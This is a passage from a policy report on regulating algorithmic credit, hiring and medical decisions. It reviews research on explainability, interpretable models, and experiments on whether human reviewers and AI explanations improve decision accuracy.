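| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

The targeted audit almost eliminated the approval gap, and the audited model still predicted repayment better than either simple model. However, the regulator's simple model had a slightly smaller gap in average scores. Targeting mattered much less in a second test, where the regulator worried about losses in a recession. There the prediction error was 0.1555 with a targeted audit and 0.1564 with a general-purpose explanation, compared with 0.1752 for the regulator's simple model. The recession was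 hypothetical. The approvals in the main test were simulated because everyone in that sample already had a card.

These results depend on a regulator who knows what she is looking for and can enforce the weights she sets. An audit designed to find a racial gap could miss unfair treatment of disabled applicants. The simple model was also a weak comparison. If a better-designed readable model matched the complex one's accuracy on these files with as small an approval gap, the data would no longer support allowing complex models. The audit also gives only the regulator grounds for a challenge, and a refused applicant learns nothing from it about her own case.

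### When firms choose to be obscure

The lender in that analysis cannot hide anything the summary covers. In *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2022), the firm chooses how explainable to make its model, knowing that a regulator may audit it. A more explainable model makes it cheaper for the firm to find and fix its own violations, but may also make it easier for an auditor to prove the ones that remain.

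Expected fine = P(violation remains) × P(audit) × P(audit proves it) × fine

Suppose the first two probabilities are 30% and 20%, and the fine is €10 million. If a clearer model raises the chance of proof from 50% to 60%, the expected fine rises from €300,000 to €360,000. The firm will invest in clarity if the clearer model saves it €100,000 on internal checks, but not if it saves only €40,000. In the second case, the firm may even make its model more obscure than it would without audits. Lambin and Raizonville conclude that regulators in this position should consider setting a minimum standard of explainability or not auditing. In their full analysis, the firm also adjusts its compliance and the regulator adjusts how often it audits, but the firm faces the same trade-off.

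Making firms disclose how explainable their models are can encourage or discourage them from making those models explainable. If explainability doesn't help auditors, an explainable model signals that the firm probably complies, so the regulator audits it less and firms have more reason to make their models explainable. If explainability makes audits much more successful, the regulator may concentrate on the firms with the most explainable models because it is more likely to find violations there. Lambin and Raizonville call this "regulatory opportunism", and it discourages explainability.

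All of this assumes that the regulator has to prove the violation. A firm that had to prove its own compliance would have much more reason to use a model it could explain. California's SB 947 makes employers prove that they followed its rules. The paper contains no data on real firms. It would count against the paper's argument if firms adopted clearer models in response to audits even though the regulator had the burden of proof and clarity mainly helped the auditor.

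### Full explanations and competition

A duty might harm consumers even if every firm obeyed it, according to Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*. They imagine two firms, such as lenders, that compete on price, quality and explanations. One lender might be good at explaining the role of employment and the other the role of credit history, and customers differ in which explanation suits them. A customer's benefit from a lender is:

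Value of quality − price − t(1 − ξ) × mismatch

Here ξ is the level of explanation, from 0 for none to 1 for full, and t is how much customers mind an explanation that doesn't suit them. The mismatch is the distance between the explanation a customer wants and the one the lender offers. When ξ reaches 1, the last term disappears, and customers choose on price and quality alone. If explanations had set the two lenders apart, the lenders now compete harder on price. Both can make losses and leave the market, in which case nobody gets a loan.

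If both lenders use the same explanation method, the model has no stable outcome once the explanation level exceeds 4/(9βt), where β reflects the cost of quality. When βt equals 1, this threshold is about 0.44. Strictly, the analysis therefore gives no prediction above the threshold, although Mohammadi and colleagues count this as a reason why full explanation may leave everyone worse off.

The paper's results support regulation more than its title suggests. A well-chosen mandatory level of explanation never leaves society worse off than letting firms opt out, and generally leaves it better off. In each type of market the paper covers, more explanation increases total welfare until the market breaks down. Unregulated firms may also withhold some information even though explaining costs them nothing.

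The argument against full explanation depends on customers choosing a lender partly for its explanations. This is doubtful for loans, because people often see an explanation only after a refusal, and false for benefits, because claimants can't choose another agency. Mohammadi and colleagues also assume that explanations don't affect accuracy and that every customer buys from one of the two firms. If regulators required full explanations in a market where customers compared them, and firms' profits didn't fall, the prediction would be wrong.

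### Why a short summary must err

An explanation significantly simpler than the model it explains must give a different answer for at least one input, according to *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025). The paper treats an explanation as a simpler model that stands in for the original, and measures complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the same outputs. If the explanation and the model always agreed, the explanation's short program would also produce all the model's outputs, so the model would be no more complex than the explanation.

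Imagine a lender whose model approves applicants if their income covers the repayments and refuses the rest, with one exception. It also refuses anyone who has moved house in the past six months. The lender publishes a two-rule summary that leaves out the exception:

- If income covers the repayments, approve.
- Otherwise, refuse.

Out of 1,000 applicants, 20 have enough income but are refused because they moved recently. The summary is right about the other 980, which makes it 98% accurate, but it is wrong about all 20 of the people who most need to know about the exception.

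The lender could still give each applicant a true explanation in one sentence. Rao argues that an explanation covering only cases similar to one person's can be far simpler than an explanation of the whole model. The CJEU's requirement that a credit agency explain how it used one person's data is similar, so the theorem does not make that duty impossible to meet. But such an explanation can be accurate and still useless because it gives no reason. For a small enough group of similar cases, the explanation in Rao's proof is just the score, such as "Applicants like you score 40."

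People also act on explanations, sometimes in ways that leave them worse off. An applicant who hears that a longer stay at one address would raise her score might turn down a better job in another city. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) proposes partial explanations designed so that people's responses don't harm them. This works only if the organisation can predict those responses. Partial explanations can also make decisions harder to challenge, because an organisation that selects information to steer an applicant's behaviour may omit the fact she needs for an appeal.

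Rao concludes that regulators can't have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once, so they must give up at least one. This goes further than the basic theorem, which would hold even if the explanation disagreed with the model in only one case in a million. The limit also applies only if the model's behaviour is itself complex. A network with millions of parameters might behave exactly like a short rule, and that rule would then be a simple explanation with no error.

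### The case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, had already used the same logic to argue that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of adding explanations to complex ones (*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, 2018). If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader can't tell which. It may also match the model's outputs but misdescribe how the model produced them. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race. A summary based on race might predict the model's outputs fairly well, but it would be false to tell a defendant that the model had used his race.

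Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. She compares it with three rules that a program derived using data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS and the rules had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions.

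The short list also makes clerical errors less likely. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130), compared with 3% of forms with three entries. A defendant can also see that the rules treat young men more harshly than young women, and object to this.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why accurate simple models should often exist. Many outcomes are noisy, meaning that people with identical records behave differently. No model can predict such outcomes perfectly, and many different models do about equally well. A large set of good models probably includes one that people can read. Loan repayment is noisy in this sense, but whether a photograph shows a chair is not. Rudin acknowledges that very complex networks dominate work on images and language. Her argument would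 be doubtful if complex models remained much more accurate on noisy records after skilled teams had tried to build readable ones.

Critics have focused on the less noisy problems. *Tackling COVID-19 through Responsible AI Innovation* (2020) accepts that interpretable models are preferable for structured data with few variables, but points out that some of the most important medical advances came from complex models that process scans. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) replies that interpretable models can solve even the hardest image benchmarks. One such network identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with stored examples of heads, throats and feathers. It shows which parts it matched but not what made them similar, so a radiologist might learn less from such a network than a judge learns from a model with three rules.

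The evidence on credit is mixed. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as complex ones in a 2018 contest run by the credit scoring company FICO. She helped build a prize-winning entry, an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each variable. Such a model can let predicted risk fall with age and then level off, whereas the five-variable regression that Blattner and colleagues tested can only fit straight lines. Their result is evidence against very simple models, but not against the kind Rudin recommends.

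Organisations also object that people would game a published model. Rudin answers that a good model rewards real improvement, so people who raise their credit scores should have become safer borrowers. This argument is reasonable for credit but not for fraud detection, since a fraudster can change suspicious details without becoming honest.

Rudin suggests two possible rules. The stricter one would ban a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would make organisations that introduce black boxes report how accurately interpretable methods perform the same task. It is easier to apply because nobody has to prove that an equally accurate alternative exists, but a firm that wants to keep its black box has little reason to build a good one. Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build,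 and that companies struggle to profit from a model anyone can copy.

### Limits on model complexity

A limit on complexity is another kind of resource limit. An automation cap restricts how much a system may do, while a complexity limit restricts how much a person has to understand. It can be a fixed maximum, such as five variables, or a charge for each addition. The program that produced Rudin's three rules looks for the list with the lowest value of:

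Share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Suppose four rules misclassify 12% of cases and a fifth would reduce this to 11.5%. The program leaves out the fifth rule, however much it matters to the people it covers. An organisation that limits complexity therefore needs another way to catch unusual cases, such as letting claimants report circumstances that the rules ignore and sending those claims to a person.

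The limit can also reduce accuracy. In the credit card data, restricting the lender to five variables raised its prediction error by 18%. Whether the limit is worthwhile depends on how many mistakes reviewers and applicants catch because they can follow the model. Only tests with people can show this.

A model can meet a limit on complexity and still be secret. Rudin believes from COMPAS's documentation that the model would be interpretable if its owner published it. A lender could also meet a three-variable limit with income, debt and a purchased score that it can't explain, such as SCHUFA's. The limit therefore has to cover how each input is produced as well as how the lender combines them.

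## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch AI errors

The value of a review depends on how many of a system's errors reviewers correct and how many correct outputs they replace with wrong ones. Experiments can measure both. The results so far range from large gains in accuracy to clear losses. In one experiment, reviewers adopted a system's bias even though the researchers had warned them about it.

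### Choosing applicants with a biased AI

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination in hiring and lending (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). To get applicants whose performance they already knew, the researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany in February 2023. These people added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and decided how much of the 300 points to give back.

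The researchers then trained AI models to predict these results. The "generic" version used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

That summer, 1,411 professionals from human resources (HR) and banking each chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. HR staff chose whom to hire to do the sums, and bankers chose whom to lend to. 460 participants worked alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the discriminatory one. HR participants earned four points for each sum that one of their hires got right, minus a wage of 100 points. Bankers earned whatever one of their borrowers repaid.

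Participants with an AI saw its overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each characteristic that contributed to it. Because both AI groups saw these explanations, the experiment cannot show whether explanations helped. The researchers also told participants that they could ignore the AI and whether it took gender and nationality into account, which is a clearer warning than most reviewers get at work.

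Participants followed the two AIs equally often, but did not follow either closely. Even when an AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid by borrowers the bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
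| Points repaid if bankers had always followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Correct sums by people HR staff hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Correct sums if HR staff had always followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

The professionals who worked alone picked applicants no better than chance, and having an AI did not improve their choices.

The AI did change whom participants favoured. Working alone, they picked the woman about 54% of the time when a man and a woman were otherwise alike. This preference disappeared in the group with the fair AI. With the discriminatory AI, choices shifted towards men, though Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result inconsistently. They report a bias against women in their summary but a smaller bias against men in their detailed results. The shift was clearest among male participants, who favoured women when working alone and men with the discriminatory AI.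 That AI also made participants less likely to choose Italians. This effect was largest among Italian participants, who had shown no such bias when working alone.

Human review therefore did not remove the AI's bias towards men. It probably reduced the effect of that bias, because the AI deciding alone would have applied it every time. But no group in the experiment left the decision to the AI, so the size of that benefit is unknown. Participants also ignored advice that would have earned them more money. They overruled even the strongest recommendations in about 45% of cases, so an auditor who looked only at their override rate would have thought they were exercising good independent judgment.

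Participants rated the two AIs as equally fair, despite what the researchers had told them. How much they said they relied on the AI was also unrelated to how often they followed it.

Participants had little reason to study the grades, since always following the discriminatory AI would have earned an HR participant only about €0.84 more and a banker about €0.43 more. The AI's advantage may also be smaller than it looks, because the researchers developed the models on the same 528 people whom participants later judged. They acknowledge in a conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, that they had no separate test set and may have overestimated how well the models would handle new cases.

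### People alone, AI alone and both together

People using an AI often do worse than the AI would alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured people alone, an AI alone and people using the AI. To compare very different tasks, they expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

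| People using AI, compared with | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| People alone, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI alone, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

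For a company considering an AI tool for its staff, the relevant comparison is with people working alone, and those results are encouraging. A company considering adding a reviewer to a system that could act by itself needs to know whether the AI with a reviewer gets better results than the AI alone. In these experiments, that depended heavily on whether people were already better than the AI at the task.

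One team ran the same experiment on different tasks, with equally accurate AI systems and participants from the same pool. When identifying birds in photographs, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 81% and people using the AI 90%. To raise accuracy from 73% to 90%, people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so people using the AI introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test this.

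Results differed greatly between the experiments in the meta-analysis, and most of this variation could not be explained. In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the work to people and others to the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22) but far from statistically significant. The meta-analysis therefore provides evidence mainly about people checking AI advice, and little about the formal models that decide which cases a person should handle.

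AI has also improved at many tasks since 2023. If the pattern still holds, ordinary reviewers would now improve accuracy on fewer tasks.

### Reviewers who never learn the answer

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the meta-analysis may be too pessimistic. They reexamined the 74 papers it covered and found that most gave participants no chance to learn. In the typical study, participants attended one session without practice, judged about 30 cases and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included experiments in which participants received that feedback.

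When participants got this feedback, those using an AI did slightly better than the better of person or AI alone, with an average effect of +0.12. Without feedback, they did worse, with an average effect of −0.17. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, and Berger and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that results were better with feedback. The difference was larger in experiments that also showed people explanations. But none of the studies ran the same task with and without feedback, so those that provided it may have differed in some other way that affected the results.

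In three studies with detailed enough data, participants learned over time to side with an AI that was better than they were, provided the task gave them useful signals. This makes the argument more plausible. However, the experiments without feedback may resemble real review more closely than Berger and colleagues imply. A loan officer who turns down an applicant never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. When the Joint Research Centre's team interviewed 13 of its participants, the interviewees complained that they couldn't tell whether their own decisions or the AI's had been right.

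Most organisations would therefore have to create the feedback, for example by planting errors among the cases. The Commission's summary of the experiment, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. Nobody in the experiment received such data, so it is not known whether it would have reduced the bias.

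### Recruiters filling real vacancies

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports a more hopeful result from working recruiters. It analyses 58,765 vacancies handled between April 2023 and July 2025 by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. The recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI has offered them a list of 100 candidates before they search, which they can use or skip.

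The study divided the contact rate for women in the database by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment. If recruiters had contacted only the AI's top picks, the ratio would have been 0.70. Recruiters who skipped the list and searched for themselves reached 0.81, and those who looked at the list before searching reached 0.85. Recruiters' choices from the list were also more balanced than the AI's top picks, with a ratio of 0.79.

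These recruiters corrected some of their AI's imbalance, whereas the Joint Research Centre's participants adopted some of the imbalance in theirs. One possible reason is that Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from recruiters, while the experiment showed each applicant's gender with a grade beside it. Jobindex's recruiters could also improve a poor list by looking for other candidates, but the experiment's participants had to choose one of two people.

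The Danish study is weaker evidence of cause and effect because recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the vacancy's industry and how difficult it seemed. The AI's lists were already slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters used them, with a ratio of 0.71 for the top picks. The measure also compares women with men across the whole database, without checking who was qualified for each job. Jobindex doesn't know whom employers eventually hired, so the study can't show whether the people contacted were the right ones.

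### Automation bias and time pressure

The Joint Research Centre's participants mostly disregarded their AI, but studies of doctors have also found too much reliance on it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on AI and diagnosis up to August 2026. In experiments with medical images, doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another trial, wrong advice misled even doctors trained in how AI works. Sánchez cautions that this evidence comes from single or limited studies, including simulated readings, and does not establish how large the effect is in practice.

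Doctors can also rely on AI too little. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, doctors scored 76% with GPT-4, an older language model, and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A reminder to be sceptical of AI might help a radiologist who accepts too many wrong suggestions, but it would make things worse for doctors who already ignore good ones.

Experience does not reliably protect against this. Kaya and Bogers describe an earlier experiment in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI, but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better. The researcher called this "falling asleep at the wheel". If that explanation is correct, reviewers may become less alert to the remaining errors when a company improves its system.

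There is less evidence on time pressure. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which four groups of three experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with more selective methods, such as working out where the AI tended to go wrong or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops were meant to find out what reviewers need, so they don't show whether selective checking catches more errors.

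Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy during busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers suspect that this explains some of the month-to-month swings in their results. When recruiters ran their own searches, the ratio was 0.69 for candidates who merely appeared on their screens and 0.81 for those they contacted. This suggests that closer attention makes selection more balanced, but recruiters' preferences at each stage could produce the same pattern. Neither study could measure the effect of time pressure, because neither gave some people more time than others for the same cases.

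### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A trial of about 106,000 women compared this with a system in which AI helped determine how many radiologists read each scan. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the scans that the AI rated as low or intermediate risk, and two read those it rated as high risk. The AI also advised the radiologists while they read.

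Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. The rest were interval cancers, which were diagnosed between screenings. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly received a negative result. Interim results from the first 80,000 women had already shown a 44% lower reading workload with AI. If every scan would otherwise have been read twice, only about one in nine still got a second reading.

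The radiologists had skills that the Joint Research Centre's participants lacked. Two of them working without AI found almost three-quarters of cancers, while the HR staff and bankers did no better than random choice. Outcomes are also fairly clear in medicine, because further tests can confirm a suspected cancer and a missed one may become apparent later, whereas an applicant refused by a bank gets no later chance to prove the bank wrong. The trial also used AI to focus the radiologists' effort on the riskiest scans, while the Joint Research Centre had people review every case in the same way.

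The trial does not show how many AI errors the radiologists caught. It compared people using AI with people alone, which is the comparison where Vaccaro and colleagues also found a clear benefit. No group had its scans read by AI alone. The trial also cannot separate the effect of directing radiologists' effort from the effect of the advice they saw, because both applied to the same women's scans.

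How much the extra detection helped patients is also uncertain. According to Sánchez's summary, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, but interval cancers fell only from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. The extra detection therefore prevented few, if any, cancers from surfacing between screenings. Some of the other additional cancers may have been dangerous ones found years earlier, and some may never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

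AI has had similar success in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which doctors found precancerous growths in 54.8% of patients when software pointed out possible growths, compared with 40.4% without it. As in the mammography trial, the AI helped trained people decide where to look for something specific.

### When review adds accuracy

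The more accurate the AI, the harder it is for reviewers to correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose reviewers wrongly change 5% of correct outputs. If the AI is right 73% of the time, as in the bird and hotel tasks, they break even by catching about 14% of its errors. If it is right 95% of the time, they have to catch 95% of its errors to break even. Reviewers of a very accurate system therefore need to be extremely reluctant to change its output, or to see only cases where it is likely to be wrong.

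To catch an AI's errors, human reviewers need to make different mistakes from the AI. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic written cases. Combined diagnoses from people and AI systems were more accurate than those from either alone, because their errors differed and tended to cancel out. The researchers combined the answers in this study, so nobody had to decide whether to trust the AI.

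A reviewer who has already seen the AI's answer may judge the case less independently. One Swedish screening study avoided this by having two radiologists read each scan without knowing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the scan went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. DWP hides the fraud score from its staff for a similar reason. But independent judgement takes more time than approving an output, because the reviewer has to work through the whole case.

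On this evidence, having a trained radiologist take a second look at a suspicious scan is a good use of time. Having a recruiter approve an AI's ranking is much less promising when the recruiter has only six facts about each applicant and the AI has already used them all. The recruiter could contribute more after speaking to the applicant or checking her references.

### From online tasks to real work

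The Joint Research Centre's participants were professionals, but instead of doing their normal jobs, they predicted how strangers would perform in a sums test or a repayment game, and they could not ask for more information. In later discussions, some found the set-up relevant to their work but criticised the choice of characteristics and the way the AI presented its advice. A banker with a full credit file might predict better than chance, and might then be better at spotting bad advice.

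Other differences make real review harder. An experiment with 12 or 30 cases can't reproduce the boredom of checking hundreds a day. Reviewers are also more likely to stay alert when the AI is wrong in a quarter of cases than when they may go hours without seeing an error. Their skills may also fade as they get used to working with AI. In one before-and-after study that Sánchez cites, doctors who had used AI routinely in colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients when they worked without it, down from 28.4% before its introduction. Something else that changed over the same period may explain the decline, but a one-hour experiment could not have detected a decline like this.

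The type of participant made no significant difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, which included doctors, students and people recruited online. That is some reason to take experiments with non-professionals seriously. The size of an effect is less likely to carry over to other settings than its cause. Reviewers who can't judge a case for themselves will struggle to recognise bad advice in any setting, but bankers elsewhere won't necessarily follow 55% of strong recommendations.

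### Accountability and dignity

Defenders of human review can fairly argue that its purpose includes accountability and respect for the dignity of the person affected, as well as accuracy. None of these experiments measured those other benefits, so poor accuracy results do not show that review is pointless.

The results cast doubt on whether ordinary review provides accountability or gives applicants someone who will stand up for them. Accountability requires a reviewer who can say why she decided as she did, but participants in the Joint Research Centre's study could not accurately report how far they had relied on the AI. A banker might therefore sincerely give a refused applicant a false reason. In the interviews, participants also saw it as their role to represent their employer's point of view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, so such reviewers may not stand up for an applicant.

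It is also hard to see how choosing between two columns of grades respects a person's dignity. A conversation in which she can explain her circumstances to someone with the power to change the decision would respect it better. An organisation can offer that without making staff approve every output. It should still check whether the arrangement works, because human oversight that nobody assesses may fail to protect people and could even leave them worse off, as *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues.

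When human review makes decisions less accurate, it harms some of the people it is supposed to respect. A fall in accuracy from 73% to 69%, as in the hotel task, would mean 40 more wrong decisions in every 1,000. That may be acceptable when the decision is a moral judgement on someone, such as whether to dismiss her for dishonesty. It would be very hard to justify in breast screening, where a woman most needs to know whether she has cancer.

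## Experiments on whether explanations improve review and challenge

Explaining an AI's advice might help reviewers tell good advice from bad and help refused applicants see what to dispute. The Joint Research Centre's experiment could not test this, but other researchers have compared people given an explanation with people given only the AI's advice. On average, explanations make reviewers slightly more accurate. In several recent experiments, however, explanations mainly led people to follow the AI more often and made them little or no better at spotting its mistakes.

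### Four explanations of one refusal

Suppose a bank's model refuses Maria a loan of €10,000. She has been in her job for eight months, earns €2,400 a month and missed two card payments last year. The pass mark is 60 points, which is also the average applicant's score, and Maria scored 52. The bank could explain the refusal in four ways.

| Type | What the bank tells Maria | What this leaves out |
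|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution (which inputs mattered) | Short time in job: −9 points. Missed payments: −6. Income: +7. | What she would need to change |
| Counterfactual (what change would flip the outcome) | With 24 months in your job instead of eight, you would have passed. | The missed payments, and other changes that would also work |
| Example-based (similar cases) | Three earlier borrowers with records like yours did not repay. | Which similarities mattered |
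| Free-text reasons | Your recent job change and missed payments suggest that you might struggle with repayments. | How much each factor counted |

All four explanations concern Maria's own case, but a bank can also explain its model as a whole, for example by publishing its general rules. Language models increasingly write the free-text reasons, and the value of those reasons depends on what information the language model was given. If it was given the points in the first row, it can put them into plain words, but if it was given only Maria's file and the refusal, it can write an equally convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the bank's model scored her.

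### A small average gain

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles on the first three types. In every study, participants made decisions that were either right or wrong, and separate groups worked with and without explanations. The effects are in Hedges' g, as in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis.

| People with explained AI advice, compared with | Participants | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
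|---|---|---|---|
| People with no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| People with AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The larger effect includes the benefit of the advice itself, so only the smaller one measures what explanations add. If scores follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person with an explanation would score higher than a randomly chosen person without one about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference.

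Even this gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear randomisation or researchers dropping participants from the analysis. The average gain from explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05 in those with a low risk, where the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.14. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

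The differences between the three types of explanation could easily be due to chance. The average gain was 0.11 for feature attribution (0.02 to 0.19), 0.07 for similar cases (−0.14 to 0.27) and −0.02 for counterfactuals (−0.26 to 0.21). Only the gain for feature attribution was statistically significant. Haag suggests that the benefit depends on how well an explanation fits the task, which its type alone does not determine.

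These results do not contradict the CJEU's suggestion that a counterfactual could be enough explanation for a refused customer. Haag measured how accurately people decided cases with an AI's help, whereas the court considered whether a customer could understand a decision about herself.

### Persuading and informing

An explanation persuades if it makes people follow the AI more often, whether the AI is right or wrong. It informs if it helps them follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often. Overall accuracy cannot separate the two. For a yes-or-no decision:

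Change in accuracy = a × (change in how often people follow right advice) − (1 − a) × (change in how often they follow wrong advice)

Here a is the share of the AI's advice that is right. If a is 75% and an explanation makes people follow all advice, right or wrong, 8 percentage points more often, accuracy rises by 6 − 2 = 4 points, even though people are no better at spotting errors. With the same explanation, accuracy would not change if a were 50%, and would fall by 1.6 points if a were 40%.

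Researchers therefore need to report separately how often people follow right and wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), describes a stricter method, in which participants make a decision before they see the advice. Without that initial decision, researchers can't distinguish people the AI persuaded from people who already agreed with it. With it, they can calculate how often people who were initially wrong switch to right advice, and how often people who were initially right keep their decision when the AI is wrong.

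Asking people how much they trust the AI doesn't measure how well they review or challenge its decisions. A reviewer may trust a system highly just because it usually agrees with her.

### Reasons written by language models

In November 2026, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues published *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. Each participant saw 16 adverts with photographs and technical details, along with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Half saw only the AI's overall advice, while the other half also saw two separate assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the details. Some participants in each half also received written explanations.

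| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 61.8% | 67.8% | 56.2% |
| Overall advice with explanation | 63.9% | 71.9% | 60.0% |
| Overall and separate advice | 63.1% | 72.1% | 63.6% |
| Overall and separate advice with explanations | 66.9% | 77.4% | 64.6% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions, which Mishra and colleagues call appropriate reliance, by 2.1 percentage points for people with only the overall advice and by 3.8 points for the rest. Only the second gain was statistically significant on its own. In both comparisons, people with explanations followed right advice more often. They also followed wrong advice slightly more often, though that increase could be due to chance. There was no reliable sign that explanations helped anyone tell good advice from bad.

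Every group would have done better by always following the AI, which was correct 75% of the time. Persuading people to follow the AI therefore improved accuracy in this task. It would reduce accuracy for a group of applicants about whom the AI is usually wrong.

The separate assessments had a similar effect. Participants relied more on the advice when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had chosen the adverts so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Disagreement didn't change their decisions. A bank that shows its reviewers several scores from one system could give them the same false reassurance.

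*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, May 2026) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's advice without making their predictions more accurate. In the experiment, 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o's advice was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the wording of the request. Some participants saw only the advice, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

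People given neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people given advice alone, but no style of explanation significantly changed accuracy. The researchers found that the extra reliance came largely from cases where the AI was wrong. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so other researchers need to test the pattern again.

Reliance tapered off with the most persuasive style, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off, although Marusich and colleagues had expected that style to increase reliance most. A bank therefore can't assume that its explanations are safe just because their tone is neutral.

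Participants in both experiments had some chance of working out the answer themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied what happens when people can't. They gave high school graduates problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, together with answers from an AI that was right half the time.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
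|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
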